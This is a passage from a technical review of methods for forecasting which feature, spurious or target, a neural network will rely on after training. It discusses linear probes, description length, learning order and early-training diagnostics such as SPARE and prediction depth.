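Newer language models show the same separation. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed internal components of Gemma-2-2B that supported a toxicity probe but not the model's next word. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next word never changed. Removing components that supported only the next word changed it every time and left the probe score almost intact. The separation is not always complete. For truthfulness, removing the probe's components changed the next word in 25% of cases, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found some components that influenced both a probe and the model's answers.

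These experiments test whether a model uses a feature now. A forecaster claims instead that if the model can read a feature now, it will come to use that feature after more training. Finding that a model doesn't use some information now doesn't refute that claim, because the model may start using it during fine-tuning. But it does mean that a pretrained model contains many decodable features, most of which may never matter for a given task. Ravichander and colleagues suggested that future work examine whether models learn to use the information that probes detect in them.

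### Ceilings, layers and token positions

Probe accuracy can't rank features when it is near 100% for all of them. If a probe reads both language and code correctly on 99% of 1,000 test texts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a small difference between them means little. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe using all 4,096 activations distinguished the tasks at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B, so its accuracy didn't show which layer mattered. A probe restricted to a single direction narrowed the candidates to layers 0 to 15 but could not identify layer 5, where changing the activations had the largest effect.

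A weaker probe, or one trained on fewer examples, can therefore reveal differences between features that a stronger probe predicts equally well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using that probe.

Probe accuracies are also hard to compare when they are below the ceiling. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different sets of answers and may differ in difficulty, so this gap does not show that the speaker matters more to the model. The paper proposes predicting the activations from the features instead. Ivanova and colleagues also recommend this for comparing features, because two equally decodable features may explain very different shares of the variation in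 the activations. Li and colleagues' variance shares apply a similar idea to the raw input. But a feature that explains more of the variation in the activations does not necessarily have more influence on the model's answers.

The result can also depend on which layer is probed. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe's F-score rose from 0.464 at the first layer to 0.786 at layer 18. Palit and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B represented truthfulness most strongly in its middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment emerged later. A ranking of features from one layer may therefore depend on the forecaster's choice of layer. Hermann and Lampinen, however, found the same order of colour, shape and texture in every AlexNet layer they probed.

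With text, the forecaster also has to choose which token (a word or part of a word) to probe. A probe would probably detect the language more easily from activations at a word in a Spanish comment than from those at a bracket. It is safest to fix the token position in advance and choose the layer using data that isn't used for the final score.

### What survives in a model that takes the shortcut

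A trained classifier may rely on a spurious feature and still represent the target well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this with versions of Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one version, every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every land bird over land. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on this version, and it reached 38.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% on the worse of the two bird types, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey.

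Both results are possible because the network's output was roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", and a particular waterbird contributes +2 while a land background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as a land bird even though it recognizes the waterbird. Against a grey background that contributes nothing, the total is +2 and the classification is correct.

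Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on images that joined a spurious feature, the digit 0 or 1, to a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the network had 0% accuracy on the worst conflicting combination. The researchers then froze the network and trained a logistic regression on its last convolutional features, using data where the digit no longer predicted the label. The regression predicted the target with high accuracy when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It was less accurate when the picture was a car or truck, unless the network's training set had included some conflicting examples.

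Retraining the last layer this way can repair a classifier with little compute. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that after such retraining, features from ordinary training were nearly as good as those from methods designed to prevent shortcuts. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference, so the forecaster should probe the exact model the developer plans to train.

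The target does not always remain readable by a probe after training. In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyzes a simplified model in which ordinary training guarantees good features for the target only if the target's relation to the label is less noisy than the spurious feature's. On the grid of code and prose, neither relation has any noise, so there is no such guarantee.

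This evidence means that a model may not use the target feature even if a probe can read it before training. Probing the trained model is also a poor way to check the forecast. A probe might read bird and background equally well from the Waterbirds network, while testing the network on images where the two conflict would show that the background often determines its answer.

### A probe used as a forecast

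Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether a probe on a pretrained language model predicts what the model does after fine-tuning. They took relations the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on some places without mentioning continents, so that it learned "crab" for Paris, and then tested whether it gave "crab" for Munich.

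Before fine-tuning, they trained a probe to read the continent from the activations at the last token of the place's name. To keep the probe weak, they reduced the activations to 16 dimensions, a number fixed in advance. They chose the layer by cross-validation within the fine-tuning examples, so neither the probe nor the choice of layer depended on places like Munich.

Mehri and Schütze measured the probe's accuracy relative to always giving the most common answer. Across 70 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the held-out examples, within each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original relation, the number of possible answers, the number of fine-tuning examples, and how often the names occurred in pretraining text.

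The probe also helped to explain the fine-tuned models' errors. A wrong answer of "zebra" for Munich, for example, corresponded to Asia. The continents that wrong answers corresponded to were more often among the probe's top answers for the place than among the pretrained model's own. This makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects some relations being easier than others.

These probes predicted how well a model would generalize from one known relation. The researchers did not set a second relation against it, so the main alternative was for the model to memorize each place separately. To test a forecast of spurious features, they could fine-tune a model on examples where two known relations give the same label, then test it on examples where the relations disagree. The probe would have to predict which relation the model follows, including when both are easy to decode.

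## Does description length predict how much counter-evidence a model needs?

Two probes can both have nearly perfect accuracy even though one learned its feature from ten labelled examples and the other needed thousands. Description length measures this difference by counting the bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. If a model can learn the feature from a few examples, the labels take few bits to send.

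Voita and Titov introduced this score to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They computed it in two ways. The easier one to implement uses the online, or prequential, code, which Jorma Rissanen described in 1984.

### The online code

Suppose Alice has 1,000 texts, each labelled as Spanish or English, and Bob has the same texts without the labels. They agree on a model, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first ten labels at one bit each, because Bob cannot predict them yet. Both then train the model on those ten labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next 90. If the model gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.014 bits. Both retrain on all 100 labels, and Alice sends the remaining 900 in the same way. She doesn't need to send the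 model's weights, because Bob can reproduce them.

For n labels with K possible values, and blocks ending at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | inputs)

where pᵢ is the model trained on the first tᵢ labels and i runs from 1 to S − 1. The sum is the model's loss, in bits, on labels it has not trained on yet.

The table compares a spurious feature (language) with a target feature (code or prose), using blocks that end at 10, 100 and 1,000 labels. The losses are invented for illustration.

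| Block | Number of labels | Language: bits per label | Language: total | Code: bits per label | Code: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 11–100 | 90 | 0.2 | 18 | 0.9 | 81 |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.3 | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | | **46** | | **361** |

The ratio of the two code lengths is 46/361, or 0.13. Without a model, each feature would cost 1,000 bits.

The total is also the area under a stepped learning curve, which plots the loss against the number of labels the model has trained on. Each block adds a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the average loss on them. If a model learns a feature from fewer labels, its curve drops sooner and the area is smaller.

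Block size affects the result. If Alice sent all the last 990 labels using the model trained on ten, language would take 208 bits and code 901, and the ratio would rise to 0.23, so a forecaster has to use the same blocks for every feature.

Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo with the random word labels from Hewitt and Liang's control task. At the lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code ranked the two tasks more sensibly, needing 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the parts of speech. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe.

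### Slow learning or noisy labels

A long code can mean that a feature takes many examples to learn or that its labels are partly unpredictable. Suppose the loss for code in the example levels off at 0.3 bits per label however much data the model gets, because some of the labels are wrong. Over 1,000 labels, noise then accounts for 300 of the 361 bits and learning for the other 61. If the loss instead falls to nearly zero once the model has trained on all 1,000 labels, almost all 361 bits come from learning.

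Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two parts by subtracting what the labels would cost under the final model:

excess = L − n × (final model's loss on new data)

Random labels have a long code but an excess near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and did not use it to compare spurious features.

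Researchers also use this kind of subtraction to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the trained model itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports it more firmly by proving that a similar excess, called prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

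### The test on artificial sequences

Lovering and colleagues used the online code to study why fine-tuned models ignore information that probes can find, as when BERT relies on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. They expected a model to need less counter-evidence when the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one. They measured this as

relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

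where MDL, short for minimum description length, is the length of the online code. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. In the worked example it is 0.13, so the model should need a lot of counter-evidence before it prefers code to language.

The first test used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers drawn from 50,000 possible values. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2, and it had a code length of about 400 bits. The easiest target was whether the sequence contained a 1, with a code length of 290 bits. The other targets were whether the first two numbers matched (about 176,000 bits), whether any two neighbouring numbers matched (242,000), and whether the first and last numbers matched (398,000).

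The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers replaced between 0 and 50% of them with counter-evidence, meaning sequences that had only the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the LSTM made no errors once 0.1% of the training set was counter-evidence. When the target feature was matching first and last numbers, the LSTM kept making errors even when a large part of the training set was counter-evidence.

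The longest codes in this test overestimate the bits needed. Sending 200,000 labels at one bit each would take 200,000 bits, but two of the targets needed more than that. The LSTM had overfitted the small early blocks and made confident wrong predictions on the next ones. If a model gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, encoding that label takes 6.6 bits. The order of the targets is still informative, but the ratios (as low as 0.001) exaggerate the differences.

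### The test on English sentences

In the main test, pretrained models had to decide whether English sentences were grammatical. The sentences came from 20 datasets generated from templates. Seven datasets tested whether the verb agreed with its subject, four tested words such as "ever" that need a negation or similar context, and nine tested sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized".

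In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it ungrammatical but leaves the singular noun in place, so the new sentence is counter-evidence. Other spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

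Applied to the grid of code and prose, the method of Lovering and colleagues computes the code length for the language feature by training a model to separate Spanish prose from English prose. It computes the code length for the code feature by training the model to separate Spanish prose from Spanish code. Each comparison varies one feature and holds the other fixed, so the code lengths can differ even when the two features always agree in the training set.

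They then fine-tuned each model with increasing rates of counter-evidence and recorded the lowest rate at which its F-score exceeded 0.99. The table shows the Spearman correlation of this rate with four measures based on code length. GloVe is an LSTM that starts from pretrained word representations, while the other four are pretrained language models.

| Model | Target's code length | Spurious feature's code length | Ratio | Difference |
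|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |

The negative correlations for the ratio mean that models needed less counter-evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract. For pairs with high ratios, the models learned the target without any counter-evidence.

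The relative measures mostly did better than either feature's own code length because the outcome depends on both features. A model may rely on a target feature with a code length of 300 bits when the spurious feature's is 900 bits, but not when it is 30. Combining the two code lengths improved predictions a great deal for T5, but for RoBERTa the spurious feature's code length predicted the result almost as well on its own.

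These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 datasets. The approximate 95% interval is −0.58 to −0.93 for BERT and −0.06 to −0.78 for GPT-2. These intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes the datasets are independent when many share a grammatical rule or a template.

The results also depend on how one measures extractability and reliance. Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis using the area under the validation loss curve instead of the code length. On a summary page, they also report the correlation between the code length ratio and the average F-score over all rates of counter-evidence, where a positive correlation supports the hypothesis.

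| Model | Code length ratio and rate needed | Loss-curve ratio and rate needed | Code length ratio and average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The relationship holds for all four pretrained language models in all three analyses, though the best-fitting model varies. The GloVe result is much less reliable because that model learned the target on only 11 of the 20 datasets even without a competing spurious feature, and most of its tasks needed 50% counter-evidence regardless of the ratio.

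A forecaster also can't convert a ratio directly into a rate of counter-evidence, and would have to calibrate the relationship for each model and training method. T5, for example, generally needed more counter-evidence than the other language models, possibly because the researchers attached a linear classifier to it instead of having it answer in text, as it did in pretraining.

### How much of a forecast is it?

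Lovering and colleagues describe their measure as a property of the pretrained representation, but they computed it by training the whole model instead of a probe on frozen activations. Their code length therefore measures how readily the model learns each feature separately, under the same kind of training that later determines which of the two it relies on. This makes the measurement close to a pilot run. They did not test whether a code length from a frozen model would predict the results equally well.

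Measuring one feature's code length takes roughly as much training as one run on the full dataset. The method trains the model ten times, on subsets that grow from 0.1% to 50% of the data, and together these subsets contain about as many examples as a dataset of that size. For a single pair of features, a developer could instead fine-tune the model on the real data and run a conflict test. Code lengths require less training than direct tests when there are many candidate features, since twenty features require 20 code lengths but 190 pairwise tests.

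The conflict test on English sentences was also incomplete. It used sentences with the spurious feature but not the target, and left out the reverse because such sentences are hard to write naturally. In the grid, this would mean testing Spanish prose but not English code. A classifier that answered "code" only for texts that were both code and Spanish would get a perfect score. The experiment on number sequences covered both kinds of conflict, and some models in it recognized the target when the spurious feature was present but missed it when the target appeared alone.

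The study doesn't establish a causal link, so something else may explain both the short codes and the low rates of counter-evidence. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing whether the link is causal by first training the model on another task that makes the target easier to extract. If extractability is the cause, the model should then need less counter-evidence in the same dataset.

The forecaster also has to measure extractability before the main run. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained LSTMs on artificial data, then measured how easily a spurious feature could be extracted from them. For features that matter to the meaning of the input, such as negation, extractability stayed high even when the feature was independent of the label. A short description length after training may mean only that the model needs the feature to get the right answer.

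### Bayesian evidence and learning speed

Bayesian evidence is a rival measure that also rewards features a model can learn from few examples. It is the probability that a probe gives to a feature's labels before training, averaged over all possible settings of the probe's weights w:

p(labels | activations) = ∫ p(labels | activations, w) p(w) dw

Suppose a probe can represent 1,024 equally likely rules, each of which makes definite predictions. If only one fits all the labels, the evidence is 1/1,024 and the code is 10 bits long. If 64 fit, the evidence is 1/16 and the code is 4 bits long. A feature therefore gets a short code if many settings of the probe can express it.

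The rules of probability let us split the evidence into predictions made one label at a time:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If we reverse the sign and take the logarithm in base 2, this is an online code with one label per block and a model that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses this identity to link evidence to learning speed, because a model that predicts well after only a few examples has higher evidence.

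Speed here means the number of examples needed, which may differ from the number of training steps. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a model can have higher evidence and still take more steps to train if it starts with a better guess about the first example. The online code partly avoids this problem by counting one bit per label in the first block for every two-valued feature.

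Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, computed the evidence for 28 language tasks, choosing the best probe for each representation rather than using one probe for all. Random representations never beat pretrained ones, though they can when researchers compare probes by accuracy. For most tasks on single words or word pairs, the best probe for a pretrained representation was nonlinear. If this also holds for spurious features, a ranking based only on linear probes could be misleading.

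A forecaster could adapt the method by keeping one pretrained model and computing the evidence for each candidate feature's labels. This would use frozen activations, so it would resemble a pilot run less than Lovering and colleagues' measure does. However, Immer and colleagues compared representations, not competing features, and did not test which feature a fine-tuned model relies on. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also objects that their measure reduces a model's preferences to one number and can't show what produces them. This limitation matters less for ranking features than for deciding how to change training.

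### Replications and extensions

No direct replication of the study on newer language models appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is by Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023). In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward for its output. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the target feature, and for continuing it negatively if the prompt lacked the feature.

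| Target feature | Relative extractability | Counter-evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Symbols added to the prompt (three tasks) | 1.33 to 5.64 | None |

The hypothesis predicts exactly this order, but there were only six tasks, and the researchers designed the most extreme ones to make one feature almost impossible to extract. They also discarded runs in which the model did poorly on prompts with neither feature.

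The 50% figure is also misleading. At that rate, GPT-2's reward dropped sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative reviews, which earns a high reward on counter-evidence without using the target feature. Several other models learned to ignore the spurious feature but still failed when the target feature appeared alone.

They also repeated the number-sequence tasks with a small transformer and only ten possible numbers. The targets had the same order of difficulty, but the ratio for matching first and last numbers was 0.29, compared with 0.001 in the original study. A ratio from one setup is therefore a poor predictor of how much counter-evidence is needed in another.

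### Forecasting the point where a model switches

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use code lengths to forecast how much training data a network needs before it switches from one feature to another. In their theory, a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost for N training examples:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (loss per example under the rule)

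They estimate the first part from the online code, after subtracting the loss that remains at the end of training. A complex but accurate target rule becomes cheaper than a simple spurious one when N exceeds

N* = (description of target rule − description of spurious rule) / (loss of spurious rule − loss of target rule)

They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the label indicated whether the digit was at least 5. In one setup, colour agreed with the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit. Across setups with different amounts of noise and different feature complexity, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. Most of the predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones in absolute terms.

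More data did not always help. In another setup, the digit agreed with the label only 85% of the time, and a complicated pattern at the edge of the image showed how to interpret the colour. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes, and less at larger ones as they learned to use the pattern.

The theory also suggests why code length should predict the amount of counter-evidence needed. Suppose the losses in the worked example fall to nearly zero by the end, so that describing the language rule takes 46 bits and the code rule 361. If every training text fits both rules, the language rule is always 315 bits cheaper. Now suppose that a fraction q of the texts conflict, evenly divided between Spanish prose and English code. The language rule then costs an extra

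H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per text, and the code rule becomes cheaper once N × H(q) exceeds 315. With 1,000 training texts, this takes about 5.7% conflicting texts, or 57 of them. With 10,000 texts, it takes about 0.32%, or 32. A forecast of the rate therefore has to state the size of the training set, which Lovering and colleagues kept at about 2,000 in the experiments on English sentences.

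This calculation depends on the difference between the code lengths, not their ratio. If both were ten times longer, the ratio would stay at 0.13, but the model would need 5.7% conflicting texts even with 10,000 examples. In Lovering and colleagues' results, the difference and the ratio predicted about equally well, so we can't tell from them which is better.

Marty and colleagues tested only a small network with two hidden layers because the code lengths took so much computation. Every point on the learning curve required training a network from scratch, with three to ten repetitions. Their theory also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, so it predicts an abrupt switch. The real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point.

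## Does the feature learned first remain the one the model relies on?

Code lengths measure how many examples a model needs to learn a feature. Forecasters also use two indicators based on time, which are easy to confuse. Learning speed is how many steps the model needs to learn a candidate feature on its own, which a forecaster can measure in a short run before the main one. Learning order is which feature the model's answers follow first in the main run. To observe it, the forecaster has to start that run and repeat the conflict test every few hundred steps.

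The feature a model learns fastest on its own may not be the one that agrees most often with the label, so these two indicators can give different forecasts. Suppose a model needs 200 steps to learn language alone and 2,000 to learn code alone. If language agrees with the label in only 60% of the training texts, training favors it weakly, and the model's answers may follow code first. Neither indicator shows whether the early preference will last.

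### When a spurious feature does harm

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning from Failure* that a spurious feature harms a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the target. To test this, they trained classifiers on pairs of correlated features, using each feature in turn as the target and the other as the spurious feature. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. In another, each class of photograph usually had its own type of image corruption. They then evaluated the classifiers on images where the two features were independent.

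| Target | Spurious feature | Accuracy after training on the skewed set | Accuracy after training on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |

The correlation was equally strong in both directions but did serious damage in only one. A second set of corrupted photographs gave nearly the same result. However, Nam and colleagues used the damage to infer which feature was easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that a forecaster could have identified that feature before training.

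*Beyond Distribution Shift* used prediction depth to measure each feature's difficulty separately. The researchers classified each image at every layer of a trained network by comparing its activations with those of similar training images. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the prediction no longer changes. If the predictions at six layers are coat, dress, coat, dress, dress, dress, the depth is 4. When a feature is easy, the prediction tends to stop changing in the early layers.

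The researchers then stacked pairs of images vertically so that each half predicted the label perfectly. They trained a ResNet-18 on each combination and tested it with the spurious half blanked out. They measured the average depths on each dataset alone.

| Spurious half (depth) | Target half (depth) | Accuracy with the spurious half blank |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
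| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%. The depths identified the harmful feature in all six cases, though in the last one accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across the four runs. That pair also had the smallest difference in depth.

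This is good evidence for measuring features separately, but blanking is a weaker check than a conflict test. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on plain grey backgrounds showed that a network can learn the target and still follow the spurious feature when the two conflict.

### Reading the first epochs

The other approach is to watch the main training run. Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for images where the features agreed and images where they conflicted. When the spurious feature was easier to learn than the target, the loss on agreeing images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and then fell. When the target was easier, the two curves were almost the same. The early gap between the curves matched the final damage in all three datasets, whichever feature was the target.

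Their method, also called Learning from Failure, uses this gap without knowing which images conflict. It trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that exaggerates its early preferences:

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The first network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy.

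The second network trains with cross-entropy, but gives each example the weight

loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

An example that the first network gets badly wrong has a weight near 1. When 99.5% of the digits had the expected colour, weighting examples this way raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.34% to 63.39%. The weights identify examples rather than features, so a person still has to work out what the heavily weighted examples have in common.

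Prediction depth can also serve as an early warning in the main run. *Beyond Distribution Shift* plots the depths of many images and looks for a peak in the first layers, which means that the network is using a very easy feature to classify those images. A heat map of the parts of the image that influence the layer then helps a person identify the feature. In one test, the researchers added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, in a different position for each of ten classes. The average depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the trained network scored only about 8% on the original characters.

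They also trained a 121-layer network to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. After one pass through the training set, the plot already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and these stayed about the same size throughout training. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network's AUROC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

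The suspicious peak appeared within two epochs in every experiment, but the researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut in these datasets, so the tests don't measure how often the peak would be a false alarm. Easy targets also produce low depths. The digits averaged a depth of 2.2 without any shortcut, so the peak is informative only if the task ought to be hard.

The layer to watch may also differ between networks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier parts of a network typically do more to encode the spurious feature, while later parts lose the target feature. But where a network encoded the spurious feature depended heavily on the dataset and architecture.

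### Clustering the early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, provide a theory of when early outputs reveal a spurious feature. They analyse a wide two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at first. After t steps, the contributions of the two features to the output are approximately proportional to

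spurious: t × ‖v_s‖² × (n_same − n_other) / n

target: t × ‖v_c‖² × n_class / n

Here ‖v_s‖ and ‖v_c‖ are the magnitudes of the features in the input. Of the n training examples, n_class belong to the class, n_same belong to the class and have the spurious feature, and n_other have the spurious feature but belong to the other class. If a set of 1,000 texts has 500 samples of code, 475 of them in Spanish, and 25 samples of Spanish prose, the last factor is 0.45 for language and 0.5 for code. Language contributes more than code if its magnitude is at least about 5% larger.

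Spanish code and English code will then get different outputs early in training, even though they have the same label. Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, uses this difference. It trains the network for a few epochs, then groups the examples of each class by the network's outputs, choosing the number of groups with a standard score for how well clusters separate. It then continues training, sampling more often from the smaller groups.

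The table gives the epoch at which SPARE read the outputs and the final accuracy on the worst combination of class and spurious feature.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Epoch | Ordinary training | With SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 2 | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 | 62.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 1 | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | Background and nearby object | 2 | 28.4% | 76.9% |
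| Restricted ImageNet | Green leaves | 8 | 80.8% | 92.3% |

After ordinary training, models performed poorly on a group in each of the five datasets, so the features visible early still mattered at the end. For the first four datasets, though, the researchers knew the spurious feature beforehand and used labelled validation examples to choose between the first two epochs.

The result on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, is closer to a real discovery. Yang and colleagues looked at the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects. Heat maps showed that this association remained at the end of training. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the examples without the usual background. This is only one success, and it depended on a person inspecting the clusters.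 The clusters were read later than for Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, possibly because this network started from random weights while the networks for those datasets were pretrained.

### Complexity and correlation

These early readings work best when the network learns the spurious feature well before the target. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested what happens when the two are closer in difficulty. Their inputs were lists of −1s and +1s. In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of several entries, which is harder to learn when it involves more entries. The target determined the label, and the spurious feature agreed with the label in a fraction *a* of the examples.

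Their formulas for a network at its random starting point imply that the initial push toward the spurious feature exceeds the push toward the target by a factor of roughly

(2a − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

where n is the length of the input, and c and s are the numbers of entries in the target and spurious parities. With 100 entries, a target parity of four, a spurious parity of two and 90% agreement, the factor is about 80. If both parities have the same size, the factor is below 1 and the target gets the stronger push.

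Once the network has learned the spurious feature, gradient starvation weakens the push toward the target. At 90% agreement, the best a classifier can do with the spurious feature alone is to give its answer a probability of 0.9. The remaining error is then 0.1 on agreeing examples and 0.9 on conflicting ones, which averages 0.18. Without the spurious feature it would be 0.5. In general, the push toward the target falls to

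4a(1 − a)

of its original size. This is 36% at 90% agreement and about 4% at 99%.

In simulations with an unlimited supply of new examples, the network learned the target more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the target. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the target slowed learning. But the network eventually learned the target perfectly, even when the two features agreed on 99% of examples. With limited data, slower learning also led to worse results. A network can therefore reverse its early preference if it sees enough new examples in which the two features conflict. LaBonte and Muthukumar tentatively reached a similar conclusion for XOR when the fraction of conflicting examples stays fixed.

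Qiu and colleagues also built a case where neither feature is clearly learned first. They made both features staircase functions, which add up terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, so a network can learn each function one term at a time, using each term to find the next. The network learned parts of both features at once. SPARE then had trouble finding the examples where the two features conflict, as did Just Train Twice, which looks for examples that a network gets wrong early in training.

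They scored the methods by overlap, which is the number of correctly flagged examples divided by the number that were flagged or should have been. If a method flags 100 examples, 100 conflict, and 60 are in both groups, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. On the staircases and on a harder set of joined images, the best overlap stayed below 0.5, and using the flagged examples did not improve accuracy on the worst group. This weakness does not show up on standard benchmarks because their spurious features are usually much simpler than their targets.

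### What the first feature leaves behind

A network can keep a spurious feature after the target has taken over its answers. Qiu and colleagues model the output as a target contribution of size γ_c plus a spurious contribution of size γ_s. The average loss is proportional to

−a log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − a) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). With 90% agreement, the value of γ_s that minimizes this loss is 2.2 while γ_c is still zero. It falls as the target grows, but only to about 1.1. If γ_c is 5, the output on a conflicting example is 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 in favour of the target, so the answer is right although half the spurious contribution remains. In their simulations, networks kept the spurious feature when agreement was high and gradually lost it when agreement was around 60%.

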